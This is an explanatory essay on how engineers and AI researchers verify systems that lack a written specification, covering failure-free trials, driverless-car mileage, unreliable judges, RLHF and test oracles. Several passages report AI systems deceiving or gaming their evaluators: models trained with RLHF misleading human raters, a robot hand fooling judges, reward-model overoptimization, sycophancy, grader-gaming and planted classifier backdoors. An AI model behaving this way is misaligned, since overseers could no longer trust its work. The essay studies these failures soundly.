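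Even when all its assumptions hold, the bound limits only the average error on cases like the examples. Suppose one in every 10,000 things the car meets is a child on a toy tractor. A rule that gets every such child wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, a hundredth of what the carmaker allowed. A sample of 1,400 also has an 87 per cent chance of containing no toy tractor. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) warn in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because these tend to be rare. The carmaker can correct for this by staging hundreds of encounters with a rare case such as the toy tractor, but only if somebody has thought of that case.

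### Trials without a failure

Testing a finished system is easier than finding a rule, because only one rule is under consideration. |H| is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the bound shrinks to ln(1/δ)/ε. For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3.

If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that fails each trial with probability p gets through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n.

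For example, a car that brakes correctly in all of 300 staged encounters probably fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such encounters. More exactly, a car that failed in 1 per cent or more would have at most a 5 per cent chance of braking correctly in all 300. A single failure in n trials raises this upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Testing takes impractically long when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software for purposes such as flight control. Its example is ten times stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours.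 A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli looked at several ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. When they did this with data from six real programs, they found that the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

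Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote on their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, testers cannot check whether the versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are hundreds of times more frequent than they would be with independent failures, and a test lasting 100 years would still probably not catch one.

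Testers can run some programs faster than real time, but Butler and Finelli point out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is right. For a recognition-based requirement, this takes a person's time. At one verdict every five seconds, one person would need about 2,000 working years to judge three billion results.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

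### Driverless miles

Road deaths are more common than one in a billion hours, but still rare enough to cause the same problem. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. That is only the minimum, as the other results show:

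| What the miles have to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20 per cent, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

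The last row also assumes a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety". Google's fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

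By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, a few million short of Kalra and Paddock's first target. It drove those miles while carrying paying passengers, rather than in tests before carrying the public.

The record is strong evidence about injuries. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figure includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, but without it the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. For crashes that cause a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a gap. Waymo chose the methods for this comparison, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed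 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

Waymo's cars also had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. This is good evidence that the cars meet much of the requirement to brake for pedestrians, although nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. It does not show whether the cars would stop for the worker in the manhole.

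The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and would have a 5.2 per cent chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore narrowly miss the usual 95 per cent standard. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so its headline figures do not give a separate death rate. Cars with so few serious crashes probably also kill fewer people, but this is an inference from injuries, and the miles alone do not establish it.

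The death rates are hard to compare. The national figure covers every kind of road, while Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's data come only from city roads it had mapped in advance. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants who could die in a crash, which lowers deaths per mile even if the driving is no safer. Waymo has also changed its software over the years, so some of the miles are evidence about versions it no longer uses.

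Somebody also has to decide which deaths to count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, as long as something touches the Waymo vehicle, so a death like this one would count. Most people would probably not call it a failure of the Waymo. With only about three deaths expected, one such decision can change the result.

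One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, thinks Kalra and Paddock should not have treated the car as a complete unknown, because nobody would put one on the road without good reasons to think it safe. The contributor prefers to ask how much the driving adds to those reasons. Suppose a car has either the average human death rate or a tenth of it, and drives 275 million miles without a death. Two people can reason correctly from this record and still disagree about whether to trust the car. Somebody who had given the safer possibility a 90 per cent chance should now give it 99 per cent, while a sceptic who had given it 10 per cent should raise this to only 62 per cent.

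### Equal scores and different behaviour

All these calculations assume that the car will keep meeting the same mix of cases. If the mix changes, two systems with identical records can behave quite differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found this in image recognition, language processing and medicine (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They called a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well in testing.

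They introduced the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person infects 0.3 others a day for ten days, or 0.4 others a day for five days. New infections minus recoveries come to 0.2 a day per infected person in both cases (0.3 − 1/10 and 0.4 − 1/5), so the early case counts look the same. But at the peak, 30 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. A health official with only the early counts could not tell how many hospital beds to prepare.

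D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied more on pixelated ones. Models for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The usual test gave no reason to prefer one model over another.

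Later research suggests that ordinary test scores are still a useful guide in many cases. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of image models and found that those with better scores on familiar data usually did better on unfamiliar data too. But the relationship was weaker for some changes in the data, including a switch to tissue images from a different hospital. In 2023 Teney and colleagues showed that the relationship can even reverse on real data, so the model with the best test score can do worse in use than one with a lower score. A team can guard against this by also testing on unfamiliar data, but it has to guess which changes the system will encounter.

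### Flaws that no result reveals

Some requirements concern things that people cannot see in the results. Suppose a login program works perfectly except that it also lets in anyone who types a certain secret 128-bit key. A tester who tried a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Using the rule of three, the tester could correctly conclude that the program hardly ever fails on randomly chosen inputs. But an attacker who knows the key does not choose inputs at random, and gets in every time.

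Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest supplier could build the same flaw into a learned classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a client who can only try inputs and look at the answers cannot feasibly find an input on which the classifier differs from an honest one. Yet the supplier can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

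A flaw can also affect every result without being visible in any single one. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed code that helped to generate random encryption keys. For almost two years, the software could produce only about 32,768 different keys of any given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Each key looked random and worked normally, so even a perfect judge who examined one would have had no reason to reject it. Someone reading the code, however, could have found that the keys now varied only with the number the computer assigned to the running program.

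## How far can the judge be trusted?

The calculations so far are for a judge who is never wrong. Real judges pass some bad results (false acceptance) and fail some good ones (false rejection). The two errors rarely do equal harm. If the carmaker's testers fail a car that braked correctly, somebody loses an afternoon looking for a fault, but if they pass one that braked too late, cars with that fault may reach the road.

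### Judges who contradict themselves

People can give different verdicts on the same thing at different times. Their criteria may change while they grade, and maintainers of open-source software have rejected patches that their own projects had already merged. AI judges are inconsistent too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked language models which of two research proposals was better. Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

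Random errors are fairly easy to reduce by collecting several verdicts and taking the majority. If a judge is right nine times in ten and its verdicts are independent, the majority of three is right 97 per cent of the time. Repetition does not correct a consistent bias, such as a model's tendency to favour whichever proposal comes first. To correct for that, the engineers have to present the proposals in both orders and average the answers.

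Inconsistency also makes it harder to learn a rule from examples. A learning program can discard every rule that disagrees with a perfect judge's verdict, but doing the same with an inconsistent judge would soon eliminate the right rule. The program has to look instead for the rule with the fewest disagreements. If each verdict is wrong with probability η, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². A judge who is wrong 5 per cent of the time increases that number by about a quarter, and one who is wrong 40 per cent of the time multiplies it by 25.

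### Judges who disagree with one another

Judges can disagree even when the question looks simple. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) had AI judges read a model's answers and mark each one that refused, warned of danger or told the user to be careful. The researchers predicted that any two judges would agree on at least 85 per cent of the answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77 per cent.

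The same figure appears in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent some papers to two separate committees, which agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept them. Leike calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate", since a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers together spend about 12 on it.

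Agreement on 77 per cent of papers is less impressive once we allow for chance. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Reviewers who agree on 77 per cent are clearly responding to something in the papers, but the second committee would still reject about 46 per cent of the papers that the first accepted.

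A majority vote can correct an oversight, such as one tester failing to see a child behind a parked car. But if the testers disagree about whether the child on the toy tractor is a pedestrian, a vote only sets a policy on who counts as one.

### False alarms on rare failures

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, and exactly one is a failure. The judge catches every failure but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good outputs. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms and one true one. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take a person more than 800 hours.

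A second judge could review only the outputs the first rejected. If it had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would cut the false alarms to about 100, and a third such judge would cut them to about one. But the outputs that confused the first judge will probably confuse the others too, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Each extra judge may also let the real failure through. If each independently catches nine failures in ten, all three will catch it only 73 per cent of the time.

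False rejections also limit how small a failure rate testers can measure. Let p be the true failure rate and f the judge's false-rejection rate. If the judge catches every failure, the share of outputs rejected is

p + (1 − p)f

If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good outputs (f = 1 per cent), a system that never fails has 1 per cent of its outputs rejected, and one that fails once in a million has 1.0001 per cent rejected. Testers could tell the two apart from these rates alone only if they knew f extremely precisely, which would take about ten billion verdicts on outputs already known to be good. Waymo's crash figures largely avoid this problem because people don't mistake ordinary journeys for serious crashes.

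People are also worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. Airports partly counter this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many of the fakes they miss.

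### Learning from human comparisons

Despite these faults, human verdicts can be good enough to train a system to do something that nobody knows how to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed this with video games and simulated robots. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. A programmer normally has to write the formula for the reward. Christiano and colleagues had the agent's computer learn the formula from people's choices instead:

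1. The agent acts, at first at random, while the computer records it.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. They can also call the clips equal or say they cannot compare them, in which case the computer discards the pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to earn more of the predicted reward.

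All four steps continue throughout training, so the person keeps seeing clips of the agent's latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment in a clip. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person will prefer the first clip is

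P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

P is 50 per cent if the totals are equal, 73 per cent if the first clip is ahead by 1, and 88 per cent if it is ahead by 2. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If the model gave the first clip 88 per cent, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose that clip and 2.1 if they chose the other. A careless answer about an obvious pair could produce a much larger penalty and distort the model. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5 and 95 per cent.

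The formula allows for unsure judges, but it treats a divided group the same way. Suppose 60 per cent of people always prefer result A and 40 per cent always prefer result B. The reward model will score A about 0.4 higher than B, as it would if every person were unsure and chose A 60 per cent of the time. Training then pushes the agent towards A every time, so the people who prefer B never get it.

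The method needed little human effort. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the programmers' own reward formulas. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, it did better than a comparable agent trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

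The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula based on the robot's backward rotation, height and some other movements. A robot trained with this formula also managed a backflip, but OpenAI judged it "a lot less elegant".

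### Training a system against its judge

Another robot in the same project was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the people comparing the clips approved. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges see depth.

Here the reward model correctly predicted what people would approve, but the people misjudged what had happened. In the game Pong, the reward model was at fault. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, it learned only part of what people wanted. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. Any human judge could have seen the problem, and further comparisons during training prevented it. For the robot hand, more comparisons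 from the same camera would not have helped.

Both failures are more likely in training than an ordinary test of the judge suggests, because training searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to one bad answer in 10,000. A tester who checks 300 answers has a 97 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a system writes ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a bad answer that the model overrated about once in 1,000 tries. If it chooses from 100,000 answers, it will keep an overrated answer almost every time.

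Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, then optimised a language model against these smaller models. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, but the score given by the large model rose for a while and then fell.

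When the language model wrote n answers and kept the best, the large model's score, measured from its starting point, closely followed the formula

d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n when choosing from n answers. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors start to cancel the benefit. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Choosing from ten answers gives a d of about 1.2, and choosing from 1,000 only doubles it. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

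Larger reward models and more training data allowed more optimisation before the decline, but a team still has to know when to stop. The learned judge's score doesn't show this, because it keeps rising after the decline begins. The team has to consult the original judge regularly, as happened in 2017, when people kept comparing clips.

Going back to the original judge does not help if that judge is also fooled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method Christiano and colleagues used. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a language model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct program. They approved more of the model's work after it was trained with RLHF, even though the work was correct no more often.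 Their rate of accepting wrong results rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained model got better at defending wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try. More time might have reduced these errors, but companies collect ratings in bulk and usually cannot spend an hour on each.

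In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened other safeguards against flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests and user trials, and OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The testers stated no rule behind their judgment, which made it easy to set aside in favour of the test and trial results.

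Many developers now use AI judges, which can also be fooled. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but developers would see this pattern if a model had learned its graders' weaknesses.

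Careful human judges can still separate the quality of an idea from the quality of its presentation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, using expert reviewers who did not know which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely the reviewers thought the idea was to succeed. A hurried reader who judged the research by its presentation would have overrated the proposals.

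### Is judging easier than producing?

AI systems can already do some things that most of their users cannot. If people can direct such systems only by judging the results, much depends on whether they can judge work that they could not have done themselves. Many researchers think they can. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Judging a result is usually easier than producing it.
2. People can therefore judge some results that they could not produce.
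3. By training a system on those judgements, or discarding whatever fails them, people can get results they approve of.
4. Results that people approve of are mostly good.
5. People can therefore direct systems more able than themselves.

There is a lot of evidence for the opening premise. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly. Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers can assess their staff in much less time than the staff spend working.

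Paul Christiano takes a similar view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check an advanced AI's contributions to safety research. Christiano thinks this doubt conflicts with practical experience of research and development, where checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Leike acknowledges that judging a result is not always easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Buyers cannot tell without a laboratory whether a dietary supplement is missing an ingredient, and shops sell many poor supplements. Leike also warns that results designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. If a program might contain a deliberately hidden flaw and nobody dares to run it, rewriting the program could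 be easier than finding the flaw.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the supplements are closer to the normal case. In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, he considers the things he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers do not notice them. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. Its owner feels the cold air and is satisfied, but the machine also pumps air out of the house, which draws warm air in from outside.

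Wentworth expects that people who ask AI systems to do safety research will likewise get work that is good in the ways they know how to check and bad in ways that turn out to matter. A commenter on his post adds that NP is weak evidence for a general rule, since it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows how to write a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for a particular buyer in the long run.

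Several other contributors reply that Wentworth has answered a stronger claim than the one Christiano makes. A chair may have faults that its owner never notices, but the owner can still check its comfort more easily than build a chair. People are better off buying things from others than making everything themselves. Wentworth responds that his argument does not require most properties to be hard to check. One property is enough to make delegation fail if people's survival depends on a system having it and they cannot check for it.

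The argument needs judging to be accurate enough as well as easier than producing, so both sides could be right about how the two compare. Suppose that one in 1,000 research proposals is good, and that a judge accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 1 per cent of the bad ones. Judging is then far easier than producing, since a researcher would have to write about 1,000 proposals to get a good one, while the judge only has to read them. Yet only 8 per cent of the accepted proposals are good. That share would rise to 47 per cent if the judge accepted just 0.1 per cent of the bad ones. If the proposals come from a system trained to win the judge's approval, the judge will probably accept more bad ones.

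A shopper can replace a disappointing chair, but some mistakes take longer to discover. A contributor to the same discussion lists technologies, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose problems became clear only after people had built or sold them, sometimes decades later.

Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, agrees that unaided human judgement will not keep up as AI systems take on harder work, and proposes giving the judges AI assistants. A person may be unable to find a subtle bug in a large program, but can often confirm one if an assistant points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail. In an OpenAI experiment, people found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a language model.

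He also suggests a way to measure whether such help works. Researchers take a real answer and plant a flaw in a copy. They show a judge either the original or the copy, chosen at random, and test whether the judge finds the flaw, both with an assistant and without one. An audience member pointed out that judges might learn to spot signs of editing instead of the flaw. Leike accepted that this could be a problem. The method also covers only the kinds of flaw that people or AI systems have planted.

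Confirming a reported bug is easier than confirming that no bugs remain. A person who relies on an assistant to confirm that no bugs remain has to trust it to report what it finds. Leike plans to train an assistant on tasks people can judge, use it to help them judge harder tasks, and train a better assistant on those. He says the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant, especially on tasks nobody can judge directly.

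### Experts and models on safety proposals

Leike's hope depends mainly on whether people can judge research on AI safety. *TASTE* directly tests part of this. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field gave the proposals overall scores from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

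The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. This was a fairer test than comparing partners, who would naturally agree after persuading each other. Before the discussion, agreement was 53 per cent, about the level expected by chance, and discussion did not raise the overall figure. Agreement reached 68 per cent only among the revised judgements that researchers said they held with strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The discussions showed that some researchers had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

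Leike had written that if reviewers did not agree above chance, this would be evidence against alignment research being easy to automate. By that standard, the initial scores count against his argument. But the researchers had a harder task than conference reviewers. They had to predict whether a project would be worth doing without seeing any results, and one AI model had written all the proposals. They were also rushed. A LessWrong forum commenter on *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

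Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearer cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, including some whose proposals were written for different prompts. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen verdicts an estimated 77 per cent of the time, so this figure measures expert agreement only on pairs where at least one expert saw a clear difference.

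The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the verdicts on 60 per cent of the pairs, and the rest did no better than chance. Even 60 per cent is weak evidence of ability, because someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, and the best of 19 random guessers would score about 60 on average. Fable 5 probably was not just lucky, since its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer. The models did worse on pairs written for the same prompt, partly because they put too much weight on how directly each proposal answered it, even though the instructions told them not to.

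Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on *TASTE*, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But the test has too few pairs to reliably rank models with similar scores.

AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure the result. In 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Public benchmarks measured these failures, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced the failures, including in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on.

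The *TASTE* proposals have no such score, only the opinions of ten researchers. When a model disagrees with them, its judgement may be poor, or the researchers may have missed something in their ten minutes. To find out which, somebody would have to carry out both projects in a pair and compare the results.

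## How can engineers test without a written standard?

To test a program, engineers need a way to tell whether its output is right, which testers call a test oracle. A tape measure can check the 40-metre stopping distance, but a person has to judge the pedestrian requirement, and people are slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. Engineers therefore use substitutes that a computer can apply. Each substitute misses certain errors, and those errors become more common once somebody optimises a system to pass the substitute test.

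### The test oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no practical oracle, and called them "non-testable". Some were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", such as a program that predicts how a new aircraft wing will behave. Others produce more output than anyone could check.

A pedestrian detector has the problem of volume, since a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour's driving.

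The carmaker can at least reuse people's verdicts on those pictures. Whether a photograph shows a pedestrian doesn't change, so the same labelled photographs can test every later version of the detector. Verdicts on essays or computer code are harder to reuse, because the next version of the system will write different essays or code, which somebody will have to judge too.

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed 694 publications on the subject. They compare any practical oracle, D, with an imaginary one, G, that always gives the right answer. For any behaviour a of the program, D is sound if

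D(a) ⇒ G(a)

which means that whatever D accepts is right. It is complete if

G(a) ⇒ D(a)

which means that D accepts whatever is right. A sound oracle therefore makes no false acceptances, and a complete one makes no false rejections. In general, an oracle cannot be both. Barr and colleagues add that a human judge arguably could be, if being correct simply means that the judge approves. A recognition-based requirement works this way, although a judge who gives two different verdicts on the same result must be wrong at least once.

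Testers can reduce the judge's work by removing redundant tests, shortening the rest, and making each one easier to judge. Programs that generate test inputs tend to produce meaningless strings of characters, and a person needs time to work out the right response to one. In one set of experiments in the survey, people judged results faster and more accurately when the inputs resembled real words.

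### Comparing independent versions

A second program can serve as an oracle for the first. Another team writes its own version, the testers give both the same inputs, and a person looks only at the cases where the outputs differ. Davis and Weyuker called the second version a pseudo-oracle, because it can be wrong too.

Suppose a carmaker trains two pedestrian detectors, and each misclassifies 100 of 10,000 photographs. If their errors are independent, they will both misclassify only one photograph and will disagree on 198. A person who judges those 198, about 2 per cent of the total, will find nearly every error.

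But the detectors may well share errors, as separately written programs do. If both learned from photographs with few wheelchairs, both may miss people in wheelchairs. Suppose each detector makes 100 errors and they have 50 in common. They then disagree on only 100 photographs. The person who checks those photographs finds half of each detector's errors, and the comparison gives no sign that the other half exist.

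Engineers often test a program by comparing its output with that of the previous version. This is called regression testing, and it works well for changes that should not affect existing behaviour. It cannot reveal an error that both versions contain, and it flags every deliberate improvement as a difference for somebody to check.

### Checking relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs with one another, so it needs no second program. A tester who doesn't know the right output for any one input may still know how the outputs for two inputs should be related. For example, eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ is always 1. To test a program that calculates eˣ, a tester can run it on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiply the results. If the product differs from 1 by more than a rounding error, the program is wrong.

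The same idea works for an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. A tester who wants to check the carmaker's pedestrian detector can alter a photograph and compare the answers before and after:

| Change to the photograph | What should happen to the answer | When this expectation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror it left to right | It stays the same | Almost never |
| Darken it by a fifth | It stays the same | The pedestrian was barely visible to begin with |
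| Trim a few pixels from one side | It stays the same | The trimming removes the only visible part of a pedestrian |
| Paste a pedestrian onto an empty road | It changes from no to yes | The pasted figure looks like a picture on a poster |

Applying the first three changes to 1,000 unlabelled photographs gives 3,000 comparisons. If the detector finds a pedestrian in a photograph but not in its mirror image, one of the two answers must be wrong, and a person has to look at the picture to see which.

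Such tests are common in AI research. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 widely cited papers that measured qualities such as robustness and fairness, and found that 32 of them used altered versions of existing examples.

A detector can pass many of these tests and still be useless. Roth and colleagues note that a system that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. A detector that labels every picture "pedestrian" would pass the first three tests in the table but fail the fourth, because the road in that test is empty. A detector that misses everyone in a wheelchair could pass all four, unless somebody thought to paste a person in a wheelchair into a picture.

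Metamorphic testing also depends on recognition, since somebody has to decide how dark a photograph can get before the pedestrian disappears, but a person can make this decision once and apply it to thousands of photographs. The test can show whether the detector gives the same answer for a child on a toy tractor in light and in shadow, but it does not help to decide whether that child is a pedestrian.

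Some classifiers can give different answers for the same picture on different runs. The tester must then run each picture many times and check whether the share of "pedestrian" answers changed by more than chance would explain. According to Barr and colleagues, the hardest part is finding useful relations automatically. People usually work them out by studying the program.

### Checking partial properties

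A tester may also know something that must be true of every acceptable output, without knowing what makes an output acceptable. Suppose a company wants a program to translate contracts. Nobody can write a rule for a good translation, but every sum of money in the original should appear in the translation, and both should have the same number of clauses. A computer can check thousands of contracts for these properties. But a program that returns the original contract untranslated would pass both checks.

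Almost no program should crash, freeze or use up all the computer's memory. In fuzz testing, a computer feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and checks for such failures. This is a good way to find security flaws. It requires no knowledge of what the program is for, so it cannot detect that a translation is fluent but wrong.

Engineers can also have a computer suggest properties. A tool called Daikon runs a program many times and reports what was true every time, for example that a number was never negative. Some of these patterns are coincidences of the chosen inputs, so a person has to review them. In a study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect properties that Daikon suggested for a set of Java programs. If a tester approves a false property, the resulting test will reject good outputs.

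### When the tests pass and the maintainers object

Most software teams rely on automated tests, each of which runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expects. The tests are a proxy for the judgement of an experienced engineer, who also cares whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change. Knowing how good this proxy is has become important because developers usually measure AI coding systems by the share of tasks on which their code passes the tests.

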